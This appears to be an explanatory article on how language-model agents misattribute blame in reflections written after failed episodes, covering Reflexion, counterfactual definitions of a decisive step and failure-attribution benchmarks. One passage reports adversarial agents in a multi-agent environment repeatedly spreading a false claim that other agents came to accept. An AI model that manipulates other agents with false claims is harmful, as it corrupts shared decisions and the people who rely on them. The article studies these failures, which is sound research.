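# Credit assignment errors in the reflections language-model agents write after failed episodes

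## How agents learn from written reflections, and where the blame can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, reads the environment's response, and chooses again. The environment might be a simulated kitchen, a shopping site or a code interpreter. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. A step is one action and the environment's response to it, and the trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps. The agent also receives an outcome signal, which can be just pass or fail, or as specific as the name of a failing test.

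After a failed episode, some agents write a short account of what went wrong, called a reflection, and read it before they try again. The part of a reflection that the agent can read in later episodes is called a lesson. This method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model, and it leaves a record that people can inspect. But it assumes that the agent can work out from its own trajectory which step caused the failure.

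### The Reflexion loop

Most of the research on this assumption starts from one design. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described an agent that works in a loop:

1. The actor, a language model with a prompt that asks for actions, works on the task and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a hand-written rule, a comparison with the right answer, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
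3. A third component, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a reflection.
4. The program adds the reflection to the memory, which usually holds between one and three entries. When the memory is full, the oldest entry drops out.
5. The environment goes back to its starting state and the actor tries again, this time with the memory in its prompt.

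The loop stops when the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the agent runs out of attempts. It does not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so a lesson affects the agent only through the text the agent reads. Deleting a wrong lesson therefore removes its influence on the next attempt.

An agent can fail to act on a correct reflection. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, structured each reflection as a pair, with the wrong action *a* at some step and the action *a′* that should replace it. In preliminary work, they found that an agent with such a pair in its prompt could still repeat *a*, fail to get back to the point where *a′* applied, or alternate between wrong actions from earlier attempts. Part of their remedy was to have the program force *a′* at the right step and disable clicks that had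 already failed, instead of relying on the agent to follow the text.

### Why one failure signal leaves so much to guess

Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to the final outcome. A student whose essay comes back marked only "fail" has the same problem, because the mark doesn't show which parts were bad, and most of the essay may have been fine. The problem is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

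Agents that do change their weights also have this problem. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and its crudest method gives every action in an episode the same score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that a wrong tool call on turn 3 is then penalized no more than the dozens of correct actions after it. In a household task from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), the agent completed two intermediate goals and then failed, and GRPO, a common training method, assigned −2.50 to every action, including the ones that had achieved those goals.

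Spreading blame evenly is crude, but over many episodes some of the error should average out, because harmless actions also appear in successful attempts. Written reflections lack this protection because the agent writes each one from a single failure, or a handful, and usually blames one or two steps. Shinn and colleagues named credit assignment as one of the things that make useful reflections hard to write.

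A pass-or-fail signal carries at most one bit of information. Picking out one of thirty equally suspect steps takes about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30), and explaining what was wrong with it takes more. The rest has to come from the trajectory and from what the model already knows about the task. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) argue in *Honest Lying* that false lessons arise because the signal doesn't identify the faulty step and the model supplies a plausible-sounding diagnosis instead.

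In Reflexion's household runs, the agent received even less feedback. The environment signalled only when a task was complete, so it didn't flag attempts that were going nowhere. In one version of the agent, Shinn and colleagues therefore had the program end the episode and ask for a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. Under this rule, an episode counted as a failure because the agent was looping or slow, even if no one had identified a mistake.

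### One episode, four reflections

Those household runs used ALFWorld, a text simulator of domestic tasks. The agent types commands such as "go to desk 1" or "take mug 1 from desk 1" and reads a sentence in reply. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced it in *ALFWorld* (2020) with six types of task, including heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and set aside 134 test tasks in rooms that do not occur in the training set. When a command fails, the reply is "Nothing happens", whatever the reason. Shridhar and colleagues noted that this reply contains no useful feedback, and that an agent with no randomness in its choices tends to repeat the failed command.

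A failed episode in the appendix to *Reflexion* shows what the agent has to work with. The task is to examine a mug with a desklamp, which means holding the mug and switching on the lamp. The agent searches some drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the reply lists a mug and a desklamp among other objects. It takes the mug, then writes that it needs to find a desklamp and should start with desk 1, where it already is. The command "go to desk 1" returns "Nothing happens". The agent goes to desk 2, which has no lamp on it, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to use desklamp 1. Both attempts return "Nothing happens", and the episode fails.

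Here are four reflections that an agent could write about this:

- *Correct.* "The desklamp was on desk 1, next to the mug. I walked away from it and tried to use it from desk 2. Next time I will take the mug and switch on the lamp without leaving desk 1."
- *Blames a harmless action.* "I looked for the mug first. I should have looked for the desklamp first and the mug afterwards."
- *Blames the environment.* "Desklamp 1 is broken. I should search the room for another lamp."
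- *Misstates the task.* "I had to put the mug on desk 2, and I forgot to put it down."

The correct reflection identifies where in the trajectory the failure arose (localization) and states what was wrong there and why (diagnosis). To test localization, researchers need a rule for which step counts as the source of the failure. A common choice is the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The other three reflections are misattributions because each blames something that did not cause the failure.

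They are wrong in different ways, though. Looking for the lamp before the mug would do little harm and might even help by accident. Believing the lamp is broken is worse, because the agent then has no reason to touch the lamp again and so never collects evidence against the belief. The belief is also reasonable given only the last two steps, since a broken lamp and an absent lamp both produce "Nothing happens". To tell them apart, the agent has to look further back, to the reply it got on reaching desk 2, which lists no lamp, and the earlier one at desk 1, which lists desklamp 1. Agents can also misstate the task, which seems the oddest of the four errors because the environment restates the task at the start of every episode. Dixit and colleagues found an agent whose task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine and whose reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

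Three of the four reflections above are invented. The one about search order is close to what the Reflexion agent really wrote. Shinn and colleagues present it as a success, writing in their caption that the agent recognises it should have looked for the lamp and then the mug. But this diagnosis was wrong, because the agent succeeded in the next episode using the same order it had just blamed. It went straight to desk 1, took the mug, and then switched on the lamp. Another sentence in the same reflection, which recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, seems to have been what helped.

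### The other test environments

Four more environments recur in this research, and they differ in how much the outcome signal gives away.

WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent must search for, configure and buy an item that matches a written request. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave the agent a single reward between 0 and 1 when it made a purchase. A low score can mean the wrong colour, the wrong size, a price over the limit or a different kind of product, and the score alone doesn't identify which.

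*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, designed so that answering them requires facts from more than one document. In Reflexion's runs on these questions, the agent learned only whether its final answer matched the expected one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a particular input and checks the result, so a failing test shows which input the program got wrong.

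Jericho is a collection of text adventures written for human players, including *Zork*, in which the agent earns points as the story advances. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) remark in *Interactive Fiction Games* that an early choice may affect how a game ends, which makes credit assignment hard even though the agent earns points along the way.

### What Reflexion achieved in 2023

Reflexion's original results were strong for their time, which is why so many later agents copied the loop. On ALFWorld, the agent, using GPT-3, solved 130 of the 134 test tasks over a series of retries. The baseline agent also retried, but without writing anything down, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Shinn and colleagues put the gain at 22 percentage points. On 100 HotpotQA questions, an agent that could search Wikipedia improved from 39% to 51% with GPT-4. On HumanEval, Reflexion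 scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It scored slightly below GPT-4 on a second set of Python problems, which Shinn and colleagues traced to faulty tests the agent had written for itself.

These figures come from models more than three years old, so they are not reliable estimates of current rates. Two of the smaller experiments matter more here because they try to isolate what the reflection contributes.

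In one, on HotpotQA, the comparison agent could reread its most recent trajectory but had no reflection to go with it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points. In the other, GPT-4 worked on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| What the agent had | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither tests nor reflections | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
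| Tests and reflections | 68% |

With 50 problems, each 8-point gap is four problems, so the exact sizes mean little. The pattern is still suggestive, because reflections helped when the agent had test results showing whether and where its program failed, and hurt performance when it didn't. Shinn and colleagues explain that without test results, the agent could not tell whether its program was already right and made damaging edits.

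Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and comes with no guarantee of success. It can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. The weak open model starchat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method. The clearest failure was on WebShop, where they ran 100 shopping tasks and stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They blamed the task's need for varied and exploratory behaviour.

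These numbers all count solved tasks, and none measures whether a reflection named the step that caused the failure. The mug episode shows that success on a task and the accuracy of the reflection don't always match. So does a HotpotQA example in the same appendix, where the question asks which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. In the first attempt, the agent found the film's cast list but ignored it, looked up the sitcom's star Gorden Kaye, who isn't on the list, and gave his role as the answer. The printed reflection advises searching for Gorden Kaye, which repeats the mistake. In the successful attempt, the agent looked up Sam Kelly, who is on the cast list.

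Two examples can't show how common this is, and the 8-point gain over rereading the trajectory suggests that reflections carry something useful. But we can't tell from the success rates whether that is a correct diagnosis, a better plan, or a stray fact like the location of a lamp.

### Lessons that travel between tasks

In Reflexion, a wrong lesson affects only the task it was written for, and it drops out of memory after a few more failures. Later designs such as ExpeL, ReasoningBank and agents with skill libraries (stores of reusable procedures) carry lessons from one task to others, so a single wrong lesson can affect many more episodes. ExpeL, for example, distils experience into a shared list of rules. Dixit and colleagues argue that a false rule becomes entrenched once it collects two votes of agreement, and that the agent then applies it to every task in the evaluation. They inferred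 this from ExpeL's design and did not test it.

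## What it means for one step to have caused a failure

The idea of a decisive step rests on a counterfactual test, which asks whether the episode would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently at one point. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out a version that later papers follow, alongside a benchmark of annotated failures called Who&When. They wrote it for teams of agents, but for a single agent it comes down to this:

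1. Take a failed trajectory and pick a step *t* where the agent made a mistake.
2. Keep everything before *t* as it was, and replace the action at *t* with a correct one.
3. Continue the episode from there to a new result.
4. If the new result is a success, the mistake at *t* was a decisive error.

When correcting any one of several steps would turn the failure into a success, the earliest of them is the decisive step. *Z*(τ) is 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with step *t* corrected. The decisive step is the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, still try to find the earliest step whose error causes the failure.

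The phrase "continue the episode" can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this also corrects every later mistake, so correcting the first mistake always produces a success, however trivial that mistake was. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in model reasoning, instead resamples all the later steps, so new mistakes can occur. This suits reflections better, because the next attempt will also come from an agent that can make new mistakes.

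Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers define causes counterfactually but often label them by having a person or a model read the finished transcript, without running the counterfactual. Even experts find this hard, and the three who labelled Who&When were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels.

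### An invented example

Suppose an agent has to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. This example and all its probabilities are invented. The failed episode goes like this:

1. The agent goes to the counter, where it sees a mug and a cup.
2. It takes the cup.
3. It cools the cup in the fridge.
4. It carries the cup to the coffee machine.
5. It tries to put the cup in the machine, reads "Nothing happens", and the episode ends in failure.

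If we ran this agent many times, it would take the mug in 40% of runs and the cup in the other 60%. When it takes the mug, it succeeds only 60% of the time, because it can still skip the cooling or run out of steps. When it takes the cup, it succeeds 10% of the time, by detecting the mistake and going back. Its overall success rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The mistake is at step 2, but nothing looks wrong until step 5. A reflection such as "I could not get the object into the machine" is a symptom report, because it describes how the failure became visible without naming its cause.

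Real runs have the same gap. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from many points in their own failed runs and measured how often each restart succeeded. In one failure, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, where the agent had only run a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. For the stronger agent, the largest drop came at or before its first edit in 35 of 47 failures. The damage was usually done some time before a test failed or an error message appeared.

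### Several steps can pass

In the cup episode, step 2 passes the test because taking the mug there raises the chance of success to 60%. But step 3 can pass too, because the agent could put the cup back and take the mug instead of cooling the cup. It could also go back at step 4 or 5 if it had enough steps left. Choosing step 2 is therefore a convention, and *HPFA* calls it one. The reasoning is that the later opportunities for repair exist only because of the earlier mistake.

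That reasoning is weaker when the mistakes are further apart. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that skips a company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 would fix the run. "Read the policy first" is probably the better lesson for other refunds, but the test does not favor either fix.

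Other researchers choose the step differently. In *DeFA* (2026), a model compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. The paper's worked example links steps 12, 16 and 19 and attributes the failure to step 16, matching the benchmark's annotation. Shen and colleagues define the "decisive step" as the one with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. In the cup episode this is again step 2, where the chance falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

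*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead looks for the latest step at which choosing again has a measurable effect on the outcome. The method has the agent choose again at one step and continue from there, and repeats this many times. Shah takes the latest step because choosing again at an early one also redraws everything after it. Restarting the cup episode at step 1 gives a 30% success rate, although there was nothing wrong with going to the counter. But whether an effect is measurable depends on the number of reruns. After the agent has taken the cup, it still has a 10% chance of success, and ten reruns would all fail about a third of the time. With few reruns the method is therefore likely to pick step 2, and with enough reruns it picks a later step.

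In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use a stricter rule, counting a step as decisive only if the correct actions can no longer reach the goal after it. They found such a step in only 66 (11.1%) of the 596 failures they checked on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, and they labeled the point where it stopped. This agent was weak, succeeding in 64 of 660 runs, so a stronger one might fail in other ways.

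| Rule | Decisive step in the cup episode |
|---|---|
| Earliest correction that leads to success (Zhang and colleagues) | Step 2 |
| Largest drop in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | Step 2 |
| Latest step where choosing again still helps (Shah) | Step 2 or later, depending on the number of reruns |
| Action that puts the goal out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | None, so the label goes to step 5 by convention |

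Naming step 5 as the cause would be correct under Naagarajan and Streif's labels but wrong under Zhang and colleagues' definition, so accuracy figures from studies that use different rules aren't directly comparable.

### Sometimes no single correction is enough

Now suppose the agent takes the cup and also forgets to cool it. Either mistake is enough to fail the task. Correcting only the first leaves a warm mug in the machine, while correcting only the second leaves a cold cup. If everything else stays the same, neither correction is enough, so no step counts as decisive even though the agent made two obvious mistakes. If the agent can choose its own actions after the correction, step 2 might count as decisive, because the agent might remember to cool the mug this time.

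*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a similar result in Terrarium, an environment where agents coordinate through message boards. Adversarial agents repeatedly claimed that a meeting participant was travelling all week, and the experiment covered 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim. When the agents answered the same question again with the whole conversation in view, 58% of the answers were false. Removing a selected set of messages reduced this to 2%. Most of the false answers had redundant support, meaning that more than one message could sustain them, so it would have been a mistake to blame any single message.

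A failure can also require two errors together. Correcting either one then rescues the episode, so both pass the test and each looks fully responsible. To divide the credit between them, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps, with some held as they were and the rest drawn again. In a simulated failure that needed two errors, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about 0. The true total was 0.91. Shah checked the method only on simulations of this kind.

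Gradual failures are a bigger problem for the idea of a single decisive step. Shen and colleagues define the loss at each step as

Δₜ = *V*(hₜ₋₁) − *V*(hₜ),

where *V*(hₜ) is the agent's chance of success if it continues from the history up to step *t*. Dividing each loss by the chance at the start gives that step's share of the responsibility, and in a failed episode the shares add up to 1. In the cup episode, step 2 has a share of 0.20 / 0.30, or two thirds. The remaining third disappears as the agent passes up its chances to go back.

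Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop in the chance of success accounts for at least half of the losses, and erosion otherwise. On tasks the agent sometimes solved, they found 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion with Qwen3.6-27B, and 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The larger model failed all eight attempts on another 28 of the 150 tasks. When the chance of success is close to zero from the start, no step can lower it much, so a reflection that blames a single step is probably misleading.

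### Chance can decide the result

Even in the simple version of the cup episode, replacing the cup with the mug still results in failure 40% of the time. Someone who made the correction and ran the episode once could therefore wrongly conclude that the original step didn't cause the failure. Comparing one run with the mug against one with the cup isn't much better. The mug run succeeds and the cup run fails 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9). The two runs have the same result 42% of the time, and in the other 4% the cup looks like the better choice.

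In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent read a test file, found the number it needed to change and fixed a bug. In an alternative run, it read the documentation instead and failed. The training method gives the choice of file full credit for the difference in outcome, but the paper warns that a single pair of runs doesn't establish how much one action contributed.

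Agents also recover without any diagnosis. Canale and Soulis returned failed runs to a random step, repeated the agent's own action there and let it continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that agents tended to repeat. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that rerunning failed web tasks repaired 6.90% of them, more than when the systems reflected on the failure or read a critic's comments. In one case, the systems with feedback reported that they could not determine a requested rate, while the plain rerun answered 30.00% based on general historical patterns and received credit. So a success after a reflection isn't good evidence that the reflection was right.

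Repeating the same situation exactly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The two diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved copy left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position as well removed the divergence. The final pass-or-fail result was the same in every case, so comparing only the results would have missed the problem.

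### What a right or wrong lesson is worth

Suppose the agent in the cup episode now writes a reflection with the correct lesson, "take the mug, not the cup". If this raises the share of runs in which it takes the mug from 40% to 90%, its success rate becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. The lesson can't raise the success rate above 0.6, because it doesn't address the agent's other weaknesses.

The agent might instead write "the coffee machine is broken", which fits the last thing it saw. If it follows this lesson in 80% of episodes, it avoids the machine in those episodes and always fails. In the other 20% it behaves as before and succeeds 30% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

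| Lesson in memory | Success rate per attempt | Expected attempts until the first success | Chance of success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.3 | 76% |
| "Take the mug, not the cup" | 0.55 | 1.8 | 96% |
| "The coffee machine is broken" | 0.06 | about 17 | 22% |

These figures assume that the lesson stays in memory and that attempts are otherwise independent. The correct lesson reduces the average number of attempts by about one and a half, while the wrong one increases it by more than thirteen. If the agent blames a harmless action, as in "I should have gone to the fridge first", its success rate would probably stay near 0.30.

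### Why one episode can't settle the matter

A pass-or-fail result carries so little information that the agent has to find the faulty step in the transcript. Sometimes a careful reader can do this without any reruns. In the example, the task requires a mug, but the transcript shows that the agent took a cup at step 2.

Checking the diagnosis against results is much slower. Suppose we think a new lesson is equally likely to be correct, with a success rate of 0.55, or useless, leaving the rate at 0.30. One success on the next attempt raises the probability that the lesson is correct only from 50% to 65%. Telling the two rates apart by experiment takes about 58 runs with the lesson and 58 without it, assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If the lesson only raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.40, the experiment would take about 350 runs per condition.

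Testing one suspected step takes fewer runs than searching a whole trajectory. The difference between 0.6 with the mug and 0.1 with the cup would show up in roughly a dozen runs of each, but the agent first has to suspect the right step. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 restarts per failure, some of them to check labels from other models. When they simulated repeats of their search, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. An agent in the Reflexion loop gets only one new attempt before it writes its next reflection.

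### How avoidance protects a false lesson

An agent that kept testing a false lesson would eventually correct it, but a lesson such as "the machine is broken" discourages further testing. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error and considers it the central risk of reflective memory. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails with a certain setting, and avoids that call from then on.

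Research on human organizations described the same mechanism long before language-model agents existed. Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that repeats what worked and drops what didn't will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. It corrects its overestimates because it keeps choosing the options it overrates, but it avoids the ones it underrates and so learns nothing more about them. Denrell later extended the argument in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to learners that choose an underrated option less often without abandoning it.

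The agent with the supposedly broken machine belongs to this milder kind, since it still uses the machine in 20% of episodes. It learns nothing about the machine in the other 80%. When it does use the machine, it succeeds in 6% of all episodes, which refutes the lesson, and fails in 14%, usually because it took the cup again. Many of these failures will look like confirmation to an agent that already thinks the machine is broken, so there could be up to two apparent confirmations for every success.

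*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that agents called Eko kept notes in a memory file while they explored a world with blocks and platforms. After 30 hours, some performed worse than agents with no experience. One had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and deleting the belief made its towers taller. Different agents recorded different false beliefs, so the paper suggests that they share what they learn. An agent that still places its blocks could then correct one that has stopped.

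Agents don't always avoid a call that has failed, though. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and that most of the effect went away when the transcript showed a different failed call. This looks more like copying than a decision to try again. False lessons do less harm to an agent that ignores some of its lessons. If the agent in the example followed the broken-machine lesson only half the time, its success rate would be 0.15 instead of 0.06. But it would presumably ignore correct lessons as well.

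Du discusses requiring an agent to cite specific episodes for each reflection, for instance three separate failures before it may call something unreliable. This would block a lesson based on one bad episode, but Du notes that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative. In the mug task, an agent that keeps taking the cup could soon fail three times at a coffee machine that works. Denrell and March found that whatever protects a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes it more likely to persist with bad ones. An agent made slower to give up would therefore be more likely to keep using a coffee machine that is broken.

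## Tests on annotated failures: how often models find the right step

Without reruns, a reflecting agent has to find the decisive step by reading the trajectory. Researchers test this ability separately by collecting failed trajectories, labeling the step where each failure arose, and asking a language model (the judge) to name that step.

### Who&When and its three procedures

Zhang and colleagues started this line of work in 2025 with Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Each label gives the agent responsible and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled some of the teams, and people designed the others. Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 9 steps in logs from the algorithm-built teams and 29 in those from the human-designed teams.

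Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of questioning the judge:

1. *Whole log at once.* The judge reads the complete log and names the agent and the step in one answer.
2. *Step by step.* The judge reads the log one step at a time and says after each whether the decisive mistake has happened yet. The first "yes" is its answer.
3. *Halving.* The judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step remains.

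With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the responsible step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%. The abstract reports these figures together, although they come from different procedures. Some results were worse than random guessing. Step accuracy is the relevant measure for reflections in which a single agent reviews its own episode, because there is no other agent to blame.

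Later models do better with the same procedures. *DeFA* reports step-by-step results for three judges, which named the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When logs and came within three steps of it in about 60%. Many of these logs are short, which makes the second figure easier to reach. In a nine-step log, a judge that always answered "step 5" would be within three steps of the truth unless the mistake was at step 1 or step 9.

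### Newer models on short and long logs

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published Who&When results for five recent closed models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The models named the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%. The percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best and worst models are only four logs apart on the long set, which is too small a gap to rank them reliably.

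Agents now often run for much longer than 29 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as fixing software, planning trips and using websites. The errors arose naturally, and people labeled every log. Each label marks the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. Half of the labeled steps came at least 48 steps before the end.

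In one of the logs, a team planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as if they covered two nights. The team later checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but the lodging total stayed wrong. A judge reading this log has to notice that the correction left the lodging error in place, and then trace that error back to the step that introduced it.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results:

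| Logs | Average length | Exact step named by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams | 9 steps | 51% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 29 steps | 25% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200-log subset | 156 steps in the full set | 17% |

The LongRCA figure is for reading the whole log at once, which was the best of the three original procedures for this model. It is still far above chance, which is less than 1%. The tasks and teams also differ between benchmarks, so the drop in accuracy down the table isn't purely an effect of length. Within LongRCA Bench, all the methods did best on the shortest group of logs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as the logs got longer.

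Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested a more structured method. The judge first picks out suspicious steps from summaries of the log. It then rereads the original text of those steps alongside earlier instructions to decide whether an error was new or inherited. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 30%, and the best model, Kimi K3, reached 31.5%.

The method researchers use and the logs they test on can affect accuracy more than the age of the model. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the right step in only 2% to 4% of cases on the AgentErrata dataset when given a plain request, and in 28% to 31% when used with a structured method.

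The wrong answers also tend to point too late in the episode. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for coding agents and reports that 81% of the system's wrong answers came after the labeled step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Either the decisive error was implicit in an early plan, or its effects built up unnoticed until a later step made them obvious. A reflection with this bias would describe a symptom of the error instead of the error itself.

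### Whether models know more than they answer

Zheng and colleagues suspected that models might encode the right step in their internal activations without identifying it in their output. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They ran each log through an open model with frozen weights, took the activations at the end of every step, and trained a probe to separate the labeled step from the others. For a new log, the probe's prediction was the step with the highest score.

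Zheng and colleagues tested probes and prompting on seven small models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probes found the exact step in 37% to 48% of the short logs, while the best prompting procedure for each model found it in 11% to 24%. On the long logs, the probes found it in 18% to 29%, against 4% to 18% for prompting. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They narrowed it with grafting, a method that finds the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and strengthens their influence on the answer. With grafting, the models identified the right step in 22% to 38% of the short logs and 11% to 29% of the long ones.

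The word "knows" may be too strong. The probes learned from labeled logs and the prompted models didn't, so some of the gap could come from the probes learning what annotators tend to label. Grafting has the same advantage, because it uses labels to choose which parts of the model to read. The result may also have little bearing on current models, because the five closed models, with ordinary prompting, already score about as well as the probes on the small models, or better.

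### When the wording gives the answer away

A classifier can learn to find labeled steps without understanding the failure. The clearest evidence comes from *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When. It produced 12,326 failures by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and inserting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Because the same run succeeded without the inserted error, this addresses a weakness of labels made by reading failed runs.

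But wording can reveal the insertions. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs in which an agent does household tasks in a text game. In one, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book wasn't there. Finding this mistake should require comparing the two steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that read each step separately, so it couldn't compare them. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs, relying most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

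GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which were not trained on the labels, scored only 56% to 59% on the same runs. They don't seem to have relied much on cues such as where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was right after the inserted error in all but one of the runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, while models fine-tuned on the labels, which had scored almost 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. Rewording the faulty step made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5, so their scores probably reflect some reading of the run.

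The untrained judges did need the agent's own reasoning. When Xu and Gao deleted it from the logs, leaving the actions and the game's replies, accuracy fell to between 11% and 15%. These runs have 30 steps, so that is still better than guessing, but not by much.

The failures an agent reflects on are natural, not inserted. AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural failures, and the judge reads each log as it unfolds. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the right turn in 54.5% of the natural failures. The word-counting classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural failures. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the inserted errors mostly came from different kinds of task than the natural failures.

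### BenchTrace's three questions

The tests so far mostly measure whether models can find where a failure arose. A useful lesson also needs to include what was wrong there. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether a model notices a failure, finds where it arose, and identifies what was wrong.

BenchTrace has 1,821 episodes from six environments: Jericho, ALFWorld, BabyAI (moving around a grid), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), a shopping task and a task of planning trips for groups. Several combinations of models and agent designs produced the episodes. When an agent stopped improving, a person pointed out the failure so that the agent could get further and run into new ones. The researchers then discarded episodes that repeated failures already in the set. BenchTrace therefore covers an unusually wide range of mistakes, and scores on it don't show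 how often a model would be right about the failures it meets in ordinary use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each episode independently. They marked up to three core failures per episode, defined as mistakes that caused the episode to fail or prevented a large gain in score. They gave each failure a range of steps, a type and a one-sentence explanation. A human expert settled their disagreements. A range can be a single step, such as using the right command on the wrong object, or a long stretch, such as walking back and forth between two rooms.

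Huang and colleagues then put three questions to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B:

- *Detection.* Does the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- *Localization.* Which step ranges, up to three, would be the most useful to improve?
- *Diagnosis.* The agent performed poorly in these steps. What went wrong, and which type of failure was it?

The diagnosis question includes the true range, so a model that looked in the wrong place can still do well on it.

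They score localization with Jaccard similarity, the number of steps that two ranges share divided by the number of steps that fall in at least one of them. Suppose the true range is steps 10 to 19:

| Model's answer | Shared steps | Steps in at least one range | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 21 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 15 to 24 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 5 to 34 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |

The last answer covers the whole failure, but it also includes twenty harmless steps, so it scores no better than an answer that misses half of the failure.

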